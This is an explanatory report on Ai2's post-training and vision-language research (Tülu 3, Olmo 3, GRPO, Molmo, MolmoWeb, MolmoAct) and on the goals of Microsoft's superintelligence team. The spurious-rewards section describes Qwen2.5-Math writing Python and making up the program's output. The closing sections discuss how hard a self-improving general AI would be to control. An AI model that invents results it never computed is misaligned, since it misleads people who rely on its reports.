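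Differences of a point or two are hard to interpret for the 70-billion-parameter model, because three SFT runs that differed only in random seed had average scores between 70.0 and 72.6. For the smallest model, five such runs were within 0.3 points of one another.

The paper's summary says that Tülu 3 surpassed the instruction-trained versions of Qwen 2.5, but the smallest Tülu 3 model averaged 65.1 against 66.5 for Qwen's seven-billion-parameter version. The 70-billion-parameter model led its Qwen counterpart by 3.4 points on average, but nearly all of that lead came from one of the twelve tests, the reading test DROP, on which Tülu scored 74.3 and Qwen 34.2. Lambert and colleagues attribute many of the lowest scores in this comparison to answers that were in the wrong format or had repetition errors.

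### How a group of answers becomes a training signal

Tülu 3 used an older reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO, which trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. For Olmo 3, Ai2 adapted Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from DeepSeek. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

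*r*ᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, *G* is the number of answers, and *A*ᵢ is called the advantage. If a model answers "What is 17 × 24?" four times and only the first answer is right, the average reward is 0.25.

| Sampled answer | Reward | Advantage in Olmo 3 | Advantage in original GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 398 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 418 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 384 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

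The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is 0.43 here. Ettinger and colleagues dropped that step because it gives too much weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. Dividing doubles the advantages when half the answers are right, but multiplies them by eight when only one in 64 is right.

Training then makes the tokens of the first answer more likely and those of the other three less likely. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training reinforces bad reasoning that leads to a right answer as much as good reasoning that does. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The Olmo team discarded such groups and kept sampling until it had a full batch of groups with nonzero advantages.

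A limit keeps one batch from changing the model too much. For each token, the algorithm maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" holds that ratio within the stated range. If ε is 0.2 and *A* is 0.75, a token whose probability has risen by 10 per cent contributes 0.825. At 20 per cent it contributes 0.90, and beyond that the figure stays at 0.90, so there is nothing more to gain. For Olmo 3 the team set the upper limit slightly further from 1 than the lower one, to allow larger increases.

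### Olmo 3 Think

Olmo 3 Think writes out a long chain of reasoning, called a trace, before it answers. Its SFT data contains about 2.3 million examples, and other companies' models generated many of the traces. Alibaba's QwQ-32B generated traces for mathematics, code and precise instructions, and DeepSeek R1 generated them for chat and safety.

For the DPO stage, the team took preferred answers from Qwen 3 32B and rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. They tested two ways of using this data on a development version of the seven-billion-parameter model, which averaged 70.3 on ten tests after SFT. More SFT on the preferred answers lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on both the preferred and rejected answers raised it to 72.9. The preferred answers were apparently no longer good enough to imitate, but the contrast with much worse ones was still useful. This is one of the cleaner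 comparisons in the paper because both runs used the same preferred answers, though it covers only one model.

In a related test, DPO and reinforcement learning worked best together. After SFT alone, the smaller model averaged 70.1. Adding only reinforcement learning gave 71.9, adding only DPO gave 72.7, and adding both gave 74.1. Each figure comes from a single evaluation.

The final stage used about 105,000 prompts in mathematics, code, instruction-following and chat. No program can verify a chat reply, so the language model Qwen 3 32B graded the chat replies. The table shows the results for the 32-billion-parameter model. The last column shows Olmo 3.1, which the team made by continuing the same run.

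| Test | SFT | DPO | 750 steps of reinforcement learning | 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| ZebraLogic (puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

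Reinforcement learning doubled the IFBench score, but the training prompts included constraints from IFBench's own training set, so the model had trained on similar constraints. The longer run erased all of DPO's gains in chat. Scores were still rising when the team ran out of computing time and stopped at 2,300 steps.

Most of the computing went into generating answers, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens. For the larger model, 20 machines generated answers and eight did the training, but the training machines spent three-quarters of their time waiting. The team increased generation speed in a benchmark from 881 to 2,949 tokens per second. The largest improvement came from updating the model's weights while it was partway through an answer. This kind of engineering may be more useful to a new employer than the Olmo data, because it doesn't depend on a particular base model.

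### Models that search before they answer

Hajishirzi has also worked on models that look up information. Self-RAG, a 2023 project led by Akari Asai, then her doctoral student, trains a model to produce special tokens that trigger a search and assess whether the documents found support the answer. Versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters outperformed ChatGPT on several tests of question answering and fact-checking. OpenScholar, from 2024, answers scientific questions, citing papers from a collection of 45 million. Its 8-billion-parameter version scored about 5 per cent higher than GPT-4o for correctness on a test of questions about scientific literature.

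DR Tulu, an eight-billion-parameter model from 2025, writes long research reports from web searches. No program can check such a report, so the model's reinforcement learning used written grading criteria that changed during training. On four tests, it matched or beat commercial research systems.

Ettinger and colleagues adapted DR Tulu's data for Olmo 3 Instruct, a version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning first. The 6,600 web-search examples show GPT-5 using Google, so Olmo was again trained on an outside model's output. With search, the seven-billion-parameter model's score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose from 3.3 to 79.2. But Qwen 3 8B rose from 2.0 to 79.0 with the same tools, so Olmo's training gave it no visible advantage on this test. On 75 questions about scientific papers, tools raised Olmo's score from 24.4 to 38.2 and lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's from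 36.0 to 29.8. This suggests Olmo had learned to rely on its tools, although 75 questions are too few to measure the difference precisely.

### Reinforcement learning straight from a base model

To train Olmo 3 RL-Zero, Ettinger and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization and ran reinforcement learning directly on the seven-billion-parameter base model. The model therefore had no reasoning traces from post-training to imitate, but it had already seen some in the mid-training data, where the team had deliberately included them.

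The mathematics run used 13,300 questions. Scores on AIME rose sharply in the first few hundred steps, then slowly. They ended close to those of DAPO, a project that started from a Qwen model more than four times as large and trained for about ten times as many steps. The chance that at least one of 32 attempts was right also rose. Ettinger and colleagues concluded that training had taken the model beyond its initial abilities, though the base model might have caught up with more than 32 attempts.

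The result depended on the base model's earlier training data. The team tried two early base models, and the one with too little reasoning data in mid-training never learned to write longer answers or check its own work.

Ai2 built RL-Zero partly because most researchers were testing reinforcement learning on Qwen models, whose training data is secret. Some of the people who built RL-Zero had already found a reason to distrust those tests.

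### Rewards that had nothing to do with the answer

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few language-model papers that Krishna and Hajishirzi share. They are tenth and twelfth of its 14 authors. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under five different rewards. Four of the runs used the full set of training questions. The fifth, which rewarded wrong answers, used only the questions that the model's most common answer got wrong. Before training, the model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

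| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain after 300 steps (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | it matches the true answer | 29.1 |
| Majority | it matches the model's own most common answer in 64 tries | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | it matches a known wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | a virtual coin comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

Rewarding a Qwen2.5-Math model at random produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Shao and colleagues then repeated the experiment on eight models outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. Both general-purpose Qwen 2.5 models clearly improved with the four non-random rewards, and the larger one also improved with random rewards. The OLMo 2 models improved significantly only when rewarded for correct answers, and most of the Llama models either did not improve or got worse with spurious rewards.

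Shao and colleagues trace much of this to a habit they call code reasoning. In 65 per cent of its answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a Python program and then made up the program's output, since it had no way to run code. Those answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time. The paper gives the accuracy of answers without code as 28.0 per cent in one place and 35.0 in another, but only 28.0 fits the overall score. After the model was trained with any of the weak or spurious rewards, about 90 per cent or more of its answers contained code. On average, questions on which the model switched from words to code accounted for 58 per cent of its improvement.

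To test whether code was a cause, the researchers forced every answer to begin with the sentence "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score to 64.4, but it lowered the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B's from 41.6 to 22.2 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's from 36.8 to 15.2. In another experiment, they rewarded an answer only if it contained no Python. The format reward then stopped helping, as expected, but the incorrect reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500, so code reasoning is only part of the explanation. Lambert, a co-author, stressed the role of code in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, writing that much of what RLVR does to these models is make them use code more.

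Random rewards can favour a habit even though random advantages average out to zero and should push in no particular direction. Shao and colleagues suspected that the cause was GRPO's limit on how much a token's probability can change. If ε is 0.2, a token that starts with a probability of 0.1 reaches the upper limit at 0.12. Past that point a positive advantage has no effect, while a negative one still lowers the probability. For a token that starts at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the upper limit never affects it. Over many steps, this would make the model do more of what it already tended to do.

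When Shao and colleagues removed the clipping limit in three different ways, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain. But these runs were unstable, and some improved by chance. In the first version of the paper, they left the exact mechanism to future work, but in the abstract of the February 2026 revision, they present the clipping bias as the explanation.

### Memorised tests and weak starting points

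*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), by other researchers, offers a simpler explanation, that Qwen's training data already contained the test questions. In its experiments on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, only correct rewards gave steady improvement.

Some of the original results also suggest this. On AIME 2024, random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct ones. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, training without correct answers changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Shao and colleagues also noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still did well when they changed the numbers in a familiar problem, but stopped using code when they retold the problem as a different story.

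*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its own experiments were not contaminated, because none of its training datasets appear among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. That rules out contamination from the questions used for reinforcement learning, but Qwen could still have seen the final test questions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. It counts a question as leaked whenever the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but a model that had only switched to writing code would produce the same pattern.

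The contamination and clipping explanations can both be true, because clipping explains how noise strengthens a habit, while contamination would help explain why that habit leads to right answers on old tests.

The starting score was also too low. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same group, an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points without any training, nearly as much as training with random rewards had. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that researchers claiming better reasoning should at least show that training beats giving the model a few worked examples in the prompt. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including a spurious reward as a control.

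Ai2 had already used random rewards as a control for Olmo 3 RL-Zero. They improved none of its test scores, which Ettinger and colleagues took as evidence that the test questions hadn't leaked into the base model's data. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because OLMo 2 didn't benefit from random rewards either, and Olmo 3's higher upper clipping limit may have reduced the bias that such gains seem to need. The control does show that RL-Zero's improvement came from the correct rewards.

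### The same recipe on different base models

Lambert and colleagues had seen how much the base model matters before the argument about Qwen began. They trained four base models on the same Tülu 3 SFT data:

| Base model | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5 | 76.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.4 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7 | 91.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 56.4 | 86.3 |

On MATH, models of similar size differed by 25 points depending on their base model. DPO and RLVR together raised the smaller Llama's score by 12 points.

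DPO has the broadest support of the methods in these papers. It raised the average score of Llama 3.1 models at three sizes and most scores of Olmo 3 models at two sizes, using preference pairs made in different ways. Training with correct rewards improved Llama, Olmo and Qwen models, though by very different amounts. In the tests by Shao and colleagues, only Qwen models gained much from random rewards.

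Microsoft has banned outside distillation, so it has chosen to do post-training without help from outside models, and none of these experiments tested that approach. Tülu 3 used GPT-4o to write problems and grade answers, and Olmo 3 Think was trained on outputs from QwQ-32B, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3. RL-Zero comes closest, but it had only seven billion parameters, and other companies' models had written much of its mid-training data.

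## Open vision-language models trained on human-made data

Ai2's language teams freely used other companies' models to write training data. The team behind Molmo, Ai2's family of vision-language models, tried to avoid this for pictures by asking people to describe them aloud. In *Molmo and PixMo*, Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) released the first Molmo models together with this data, which they called PixMo.

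Krishna led Molmo's development at Ai2, but the first paper has about fifty authors, including all three of Microsoft's hires, with Aniruddha Kembhavi listed last. According to the Molmo 2 paper, Christopher Clark led that project, Krishna was its principal investigator and Farhadi advised. Farhadi and Krishna also co-wrote the later papers on the web model MolmoWeb and the robot models MolmoAct and MolmoAct2. Hajishirzi is not an author of Molmo 2, MolmoWeb or MolmoAct.

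### From pixels to an answer

Like most vision-language models, Molmo has an image encoder, a connector and a language model. Suppose a user shows the first Molmo a photograph of a shelf and asks how many mugs are on it.

1. A program makes a small copy of the whole photograph, 336 by 336 pixels. It also cuts a larger version into as many as 12 overlapping square crops of the same size.
2. The image encoder divides each crop into 576 patches of 14 by 14 pixels and turns each patch into a list of numbers.
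3. The connector merges every block of four patches into one visual token, so each crop yields up to 144.
4. The program arranges the visual tokens in reading order, starting with the small copy, and adds the question.
5. The language model writes the position of each mug, then the total.

Twelve crops and the small copy give at most 13 × 144 = 1,872 visual tokens. The real number is lower, because the program keeps only one version of each overlapping strip.

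Molmo uses crops because its image encoder accepts only small squares, and shrinking a whole document to that size makes its text unreadable. With the shrunken image alone, a seven-billion-parameter Molmo averaged 62.8 per cent on 11 tests. Adding crops raised the average to 75.7, and overlapping them raised it to 76.9, since a word cut off at the edge of one crop can then appear whole in the next. The choice of encoder mattered less, and Molmo still averaged 75.6 with DINOv2, which was trained on images without any text.

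### Why the annotators talked

Annotators who type descriptions tend to mention only the most obvious things in a picture. Long paragraphs also take time to type, and some annotators may paste in a chatbot's answer. Deitke and colleagues had annotators describe each picture aloud for at least 60 seconds, later 90, with seven questions to cover. The recordings also served as proof that a person had done the work. Software transcribed each recording, and a text-only language model turned the transcript into a tidy caption. The captions average 196 words, compared with 11 in COCO, a standard collection. Krishna's workers had written one short phrase at a time for Visual Genome.

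PixMo has seven parts, and people annotated the first three:

| Part | Source | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Captions | spoken descriptions | 712,000 images |
| Open questions | people correcting a language model's answers | 162,000 answers on 73,000 images |
| Points | people clicking on objects | 2.3 million questions on 223,000 images |
| Questions from captions | language model | 214,000 questions on 165,000 images |
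| Charts and documents | language model writing code | 2.3 million questions on 255,000 images |
| Clocks | rendering program | 826,000 examples |
| Counting | object detector | 36,000 training images |

Deitke and colleagues argued that a model trained on GPT-4V's captions is in effect a distilled copy of GPT-4V, and that if every open model is made this way, researchers will never learn how to build a good one from scratch. The team's own results suggest that avoiding such captions slightly lowered performance. When GPT-4o captioned the same pictures, the resulting model averaged 77.5 on the 11 tests, against 76.9 with human captions. People also preferred its answers 55 per cent of the time, excluding ties. Human captions did better only on the accuracy and completeness of the model's own captions (54.1 against 52.9).

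Leaving out the spoken captions lowered the test average by only two points, to 74.9. But people chose the full model's answers in 65 per cent of direct comparisons. Most of the 11 tests are answered with a word or a number, so they probably miss much of what a model learns from detailed captions.

The refusal applied only to vision-language models. Text-only language models edited the captions, wrote questions and drafted answers. Microsoft has banned all outside distillation, so it would need its own models for those steps.

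### Pointing as a way to answer

Molmo can answer by pointing. It writes a position as percentages of the image's width and height, so a mug 588 pixels across and 224 down in a photograph of 1,176 by 896 pixels is at (50.0, 25.0). Annotators can click on an object much faster than they can draw a box or outline around it, so the team could collect many examples. The annotators also named things that were not in the picture, so the model would learn when not to point.

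Pointing helps with counting because the model has to find each object before it gives a total. Deitke and colleagues tested several versions on photographs with hand-checked counts:

| What the model writes | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Total only | 80.2 |
| Points in reading order, then total | 86.3 |
| Total, then points | 77.6 |
| Points in no fixed order, then total | 74.1 |
| The right number of random points, then total | 76.3 |

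The last row shows that writing more before answering does not alone explain why the model does better. The order probably matters because it indicates which parts of the picture the model has already covered.

The same skill helps a model operate a computer or a robot, since a mouse click is a point on a screen and a robot has to locate the spot to grasp. In an early test on Android phones, the largest Molmo carried out 88.7 per cent of simple instructions correctly, compared with 83.2 for an earlier system. On broader goals it scored 69.0, slightly below the earlier system's 70.8.

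### The first Molmo in 2024

The four original models ranged from MolmoE-1B, built on OLMoE, to a 72-billion-parameter model built on Alibaba's Qwen2. The preference scores come from about 870 people, who made more than 325,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. A higher score means people chose a model's answers more often.

| Model | Average of 11 tests | PixMo-Count (counting) | MMMU (college-level questions) | Preference score |
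|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.5 | 59.6 | 69.1 | 1079 |
| Molmo 72B | 81.2 | 85.2 | 54.1 | 1077 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.3 | 64.3 | 62.2 | 1074 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.7 | 58.3 | 68.3 | 1069 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 77.3 | 84.8 | 45.3 | 1056 |
| GPT-4V | 71.1 | 45.0 | 63.1 | 1041 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 79.4 | 55.7 | 64.5 | 1037 |
| MolmoE-1B | 68.6 | 79.6 | 34.9 | 1032 |

Molmo ranks first across the eleven tests only when PixMo-Count, which its team made, is included. On the other ten, Qwen2-VL averages 81.8, Molmo 80.8 and GPT-4o 80.4. The team's preference study also included many questions about counting and description, which are Molmo's strengths. On Chatbot Arena, an independent site where visitors compare models, Molmo 72B beat every open model but ranked below several commercial ones. Even so, people preferred Molmo's seven-billion-parameter model to GPT-4V, which was a strong result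 for a nonprofit in 2024.

### Molmo 2: video, tracking and several pictures at once

Molmo 2, which Clark and colleagues described in January 2026, also accepts videos and sets of pictures. Its four- and eight-billion-parameter versions are built on Qwen3, and its seven-billion-parameter version is built on Olmo 3. It takes two frames per second from a video, up to 384 frames, and puts a timestamp before each one. Videos longer than just over three minutes would exceed that limit, so it spaces their frames further apart, to about one every 1.6 seconds in a ten-minute video.

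Clark and colleagues made nine new datasets, five of them with human annotators. People described 104,000 videos aloud, clip by clip. The first Molmo added details from individual frames, and a language model merged everything into captions that average 924 words. Annotators also answered more than 650,000 requests to point at something in a video, such as an object or the moment an action happens. For tracking, in which the model follows an object from frame to frame, they wrote 15,000 descriptions of objects in existing footage. For open-ended questions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted answers from a text caption, and annotators accepted or corrected them. Clark and colleagues call the data free of distillation from proprietary models, but this is true only if distillation means copying those models' output from images or video, not from text.

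The first column of the table is an average over 15 video tests. The next three come from tests that Ai2 made.

| Model | Video average | Counting | Pointing | Tracking | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo 2 8B | 63.1 | 35.5 | 38.4 | 56.2 | 1057 |
| Molmo 2 4B | 62.8 | 34.3 | 39.9 | 56.7 | 1041 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 59.5 | 29.6 | 1.5 | 28.7 | 1054 |
| GPT-5 | 70.6 | 35.8 | 4.1 | 23.5 | 1031 |
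| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.0 | 37.1 | 20.0 | 44.6 | 1082 |

Molmo 2 was far ahead in pointing and tracking, though Ai2 collected the pointing test in the same way as some of the training data. This overlap seems to matter. Training a four-billion-parameter model without Ai2's own pointing data lowered its score on Ai2's counting test from 34.5 to 9.0, but left its score on a counting test derived from another group's videos at about 61.5. The evidence for the tracking result is stronger because it includes another group's test, MeViS, on which Molmo 2 8B scored 62.3 and Gemini 3 Pro 42.5. But Clark and colleagues are wrong to state that Molmo 2 beat all rivals on every tracking test. In their own figures, the specialised model Sa2VA scored higher on two of them.

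Molmo 2 8B was weak on long videos, averaging 64.1 on questions about them, compared with 78.8 for Gemini 3 Pro. Clark and colleagues blame a shortage of open training data for videos over ten minutes and too little computing power for longer training runs. The model was also weak at reasoning about pictures, scoring 53.0 on MMMU against Gemini's 85.2. It no longer had the first Molmo's great advantage in counting, scoring 88.5 on PixMo-Count against Gemini's 90.0.

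These rival models all date from 2025. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger ones, so Molmo 2 is probably further behind the best models of late 2026 in reasoning and long video, and its lead in pointing may have shrunk or disappeared.

Ai2 soon changed how its models point. In 2024, special location tokens had done worse at counting than plain numbers (80.9 per cent against 86.3). Clark, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoPoint*, found a better kind of token, which selects part of the picture directly. The model compares a query *q* with a key for each visual token, the columns of *K*:

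s = Kᵀq / √M

*M* is the length of the query, 512 numbers, and the model selects the token with the highest score in *s*. A second special token selects one of the patches inside that token, and a third selects one of nine positions in that patch, which locates the point to within about five pixels. A point now takes three tokens instead of eight, and the model no longer has to learn a coordinate system.

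On PointBench, a test of pointing in photographs, accuracy rose from 68.7 to 70.7 per cent, well below the 89.1 per cent that people achieve. On ScreenSpotPro, a test of finding the right spot on a computer screen, the new method scored more than five points higher than writing out coordinates. Of the three researchers, only Krishna is an author of this paper.

### A web agent that works from screenshots

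GeekWire reported that Ai2 released MolmoWeb, an agent that operates a web browser, just as Farhadi and others were leaving for Microsoft. In *MolmoWeb*, Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026) built versions with four and eight billion parameters on Molmo 2. At each step the model receives the task, a screenshot and its last ten actions. It writes a short thought and then an action, such as clicking a particular point or typing a phrase. It doesn't read the page's code, which can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

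The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on live websites. Fara-7B is a Microsoft model that also works from screenshots.

| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoWeb 8B | 78.2 | 35.3 | 42.3 |
| MolmoWeb 4B | 75.2 | 31.3 | 35.6 |
| Fara-7B | 73.5 | 34.1 | 26.2 |
| GPT-5 with labelled screenshots | 90.6 | 57.7 | 49.1 |
| Gemini computer-use preview | 88.6 | 57.3 | 62.0 |

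MolmoWeb was the best small open-weight agent in this comparison, though its lead over Fara-7B on Online-Mind2Web was only about one point. Four attempts at each task raised its WebVoyager score to 94.7 per cent. But the same judge picked the best attempt and scored the test, so a user without that judge should expect a lower score.

The training data included 36,000 human demonstrations and about 105,000 produced by AI agents. To compare the two sources, Gupta and colleagues collected 2,700 demonstrations of each kind for the same tasks. The model trained on the agents' demonstrations completed 53.0 per cent of WebVoyager tasks, compared with 35.4 per cent for the model trained on people's, even though human data had worked well for training Molmo to describe pictures. People take detours on unfamiliar sites, and a model that imitates them learns to do the same. The agents also had a text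 outline of each page, which helped them go straight to the right button.

MolmoWeb also departed from the original rule. Google's Gemini 3 Flash performed most of the artificial demonstrations. Gupta and colleagues point out that Gemini read only the text outline, so MolmoWeb was not copying a commercial agent that works from screenshots. But in one of their pipelines, GPT-4o used screenshots to judge whether each step had succeeded.

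### Robots that plan in space

Lee, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *MolmoAct*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to control a robot arm. Most such models go straight from a picture and an instruction to a movement. MolmoAct first writes two intermediate steps. Given a camera image and the instruction "put the bowl in the sink", it produces:

1. 100 depth tokens, which together form a rough map of how far away everything is.
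2. A path of up to five points across the image, showing where the gripper should go.
3. Action tokens, each giving one part of the movement as a number from 0 to 255.

Each step depends on the ones before it:

p(d, τ, a | I, T) = p(d | I, T) · p(τ | I, T, d) · p(a | I, T, d, τ)

*I* is the image, *T* the instruction, *d* the depth tokens, τ the path and *a* the action. A person can inspect the path to see what the robot is about to do, or redirect the robot by drawing a different path on the image.

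Existing models generated the depth maps and the paths, so no one had to label them. A depth-estimation network supplied the depths, much as the BLINK paper had suggested, and the first Molmo supplied the paths by pointing to the gripper in every frame. Ai2 also recorded 10,689 new demonstrations, which took five operators two months. The main training run used 26.3 million examples, compared with at least 903 million for π0, a leading robot model from Physical Intelligence.

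In simulation, MolmoAct succeeded in 70.5 per cent of standard tasks without further training, about the same as the 70.0 per cent of its closest rival, SpatialVLA. When the simulator varied the scenes, SpatialVLA did better, with 65.8 per cent to MolmoAct's 59.3. MolmoAct's lead was clearer in the real world. After 50 demonstrations of each task, it got further through the tasks than π0-FAST, a version of π0, by 10 points with one arm and 22.7 points with two. But that comparison covers only six tasks, with 25 trials each.

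Writing a hundred depth tokens before every movement is slow. Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoAct2*, therefore had one version of the next model predict new depth tokens only for parts of the scene that had changed. They also added a network that produces smooth movements instead of whole-number steps. It learns by flow matching, which mixes a correct movement *a* with random noise ε:

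x = (1 − t)ε + ta

Here *t* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the correct movement), and the network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the correct movement, *a* − ε. If the correct joint position is 1.0 and the noise is 0.2, the halfway point is 0.6 and the network should predict 0.8. To move the robot, the network starts from noise and follows the directions it predicts.

For training, Fang and colleagues recorded 720 hours of two-armed work, such as folding clothes and packing medication, on equipment that costs less than $6,000. They also trained Molmo 2 4B further on 3.3 million examples of spatial reasoning, then briefly on data in which half the pictures and video were old material, to keep it from forgetting. Its average on 13 tests of spatial skills rose by 17 points to 63.8. It came first on nine of the tests, though Fang and colleagues' summary presents it as better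 than GPT-5 and Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 across the 13. They report that the complete robot model beat π0.5, π0's successor, in simulation and on real robots.

The paper appeared in May 2026, two months after Microsoft hired Farhadi and Krishna, but it probably describes work from before the move since it lists both under Ai2 and the University of Washington. It departs further from PixMo's rule because the project used Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, a vision-language model, to view the robot recordings and rewrite their instructions.

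Ai2 has also returned to simulation, which Farhadi's group used earlier for its household agents. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) provides simulated environments, objects and grasps for testing robots, and *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes training robots in simulation to handle real objects. On 17 June 2026, Ai2 announced MolmoMotion, which predicts how points on an object will move in three dimensions. The paper, *MolmoMotion* (2026), reports better predictions than earlier methods but acknowledges that eight points per training example are too few to capture an object's shape in detail. It also calls for tests in which a real robot corrects its movements as it goes.

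### Parts built elsewhere

Molmo models can analyze images and video but cannot generate them, a distinction GeekWire also made when Molmo 2 came out. An image generator needs a different output stage and different training, so success with Molmo is weak evidence of how well the same people would build one.

The Molmo team started from pretrained models for the main components. Most of the first Molmo models used OpenAI's CLIP as their image encoder, and Molmo 2 uses Google's SigLIP 2. Neither company has released its encoder's training data. The strongest versions also use Alibaba's Qwen language models. In 2024, the version built on Ai2's own OLMo averaged 74.6 on the 11 image tests, compared with 77.3 for the similar-sized version built on Qwen2. With Molmo 2, the Olmo version averaged 59.7 on the video tests, and the slightly larger Qwen3 version averaged 63.1.

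Deitke and colleagues' encoder tests suggest that replacing CLIP would have done little harm to Molmo's performance. The average score was 77.2 with MetaCLIP, whose developers have published how they chose its data, and 76.9 with CLIP. The language model is harder to replace. A company that wants to avoid outside models would have to train a strong language model of its own before it could use Molmo's methods to add vision.

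## Statements and reports about what the team was meant to build

The three researchers' papers don't show what Microsoft hired them to build, so outsiders have to infer it from executives' posts and interviews, news reports, a draft code of conduct and the complaint of a manager who left. Suleyman and Farhadi know the team's plans and can change them, but they also have models to sell and staff to recruit. Their statements are therefore good evidence of what Microsoft wanted people to expect, but weaker evidence of what the team does every day.

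### The end of the OpenAI limits

Until 2025, Microsoft could not have offered Farhadi the kind of research he wanted. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at every kind of task. The agreement also capped the computing that Microsoft could use to train a model, which Suleyman called "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size. By the rule that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, a developer at such a cap can double a model's active parameters only by halving its training tokens.

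A renegotiated deal removed these limits, and on 6 November 2025 Suleyman announced the Superintelligence team. The aim was self-sufficiency, which Suleyman expected to take several years. Microsoft also kept working with OpenAI. The two companies revised their terms again in April 2026, after Microsoft had founded the team and hired the three professors.

### "Humanist superintelligence"

In his founding post, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) used "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human performance. The "humanist" kind would always serve people and stay under their control. He expected it to consist mainly of systems for particular fields, with limits on what they could do on their own.

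He argued for specialised systems on safety grounds. Developers would have to keep control of a self-improving general system forever, and he had met nobody who could give a reassuring account of how to guarantee that. He expected a series of specialised systems to be easier to control. This is plausible for a program that only diagnoses illnesses, because it doesn't need to operate a web browser or write software. It is less convincing for a coding model, which can act in any field that uses computers, and coding models soon became one of the team's main products.

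Suleyman named three fields that he wanted the work to serve:

- **Companions:** a cheap personal assistant for anyone who wants one, which would help with learning and everyday tasks and would sometimes disagree with its user.
- **Medicine:** expert diagnosis, along with planning and prediction in hospitals. He expected "medical superintelligence" within a few years.
- **Clean energy:** help with designing materials, batteries and fusion reactors. He predicted cheap and abundant renewable power before 2040.

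Suleyman cited a result only for the medical goal, citing MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that had done well on difficult published cases. But MAI-DxO coordinates other models, so its success did not show that Microsoft could train a strong model itself.

Suleyman sounded less cautious in an interview for Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*. He said that performance gains would come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help improve themselves, and that Microsoft was pursuing it. That is hard to reconcile with his post, which gave continuous self-improvement as a reason control would be so difficult. He also told Axios that frontier models were still "a good year or two" away and that he was looking for people with "more fundamental research capabilities". On the team's mission page, he invited applications in pre-training, post-training, multimodal work,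 infrastructure and products. Hajishirzi had experience in pre-training and post-training, and Krishna in multimodal work.

### What Microsoft wanted from the three

In mid-March 2026, about a week before news of the hires, Microsoft reorganised its AI work. Suleyman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees about changes to the superintelligence effort and to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in *Announcing Copilot leadership update*. Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive, took over Copilot, which left Suleyman free to concentrate on models. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft’s latest AI hire frees Mustafa Suleyman to chase superintelligence*, Suleyman told staff that he wanted to deliver "world-class models for Microsoft over the next 5 years".

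His description of the goal also became more commercial. *Microsoft's new 'superintelligence' game plan is all about business*, a summary by the news aggregator Briefly, quotes him as saying that superintelligence is really about whether models can deliver "product value for the millions of enterprises that depend on us". In November he had written about companions, medicine and energy. The new wording fits his new job, since he no longer ran the assistant through which Microsoft would have offered a companion.

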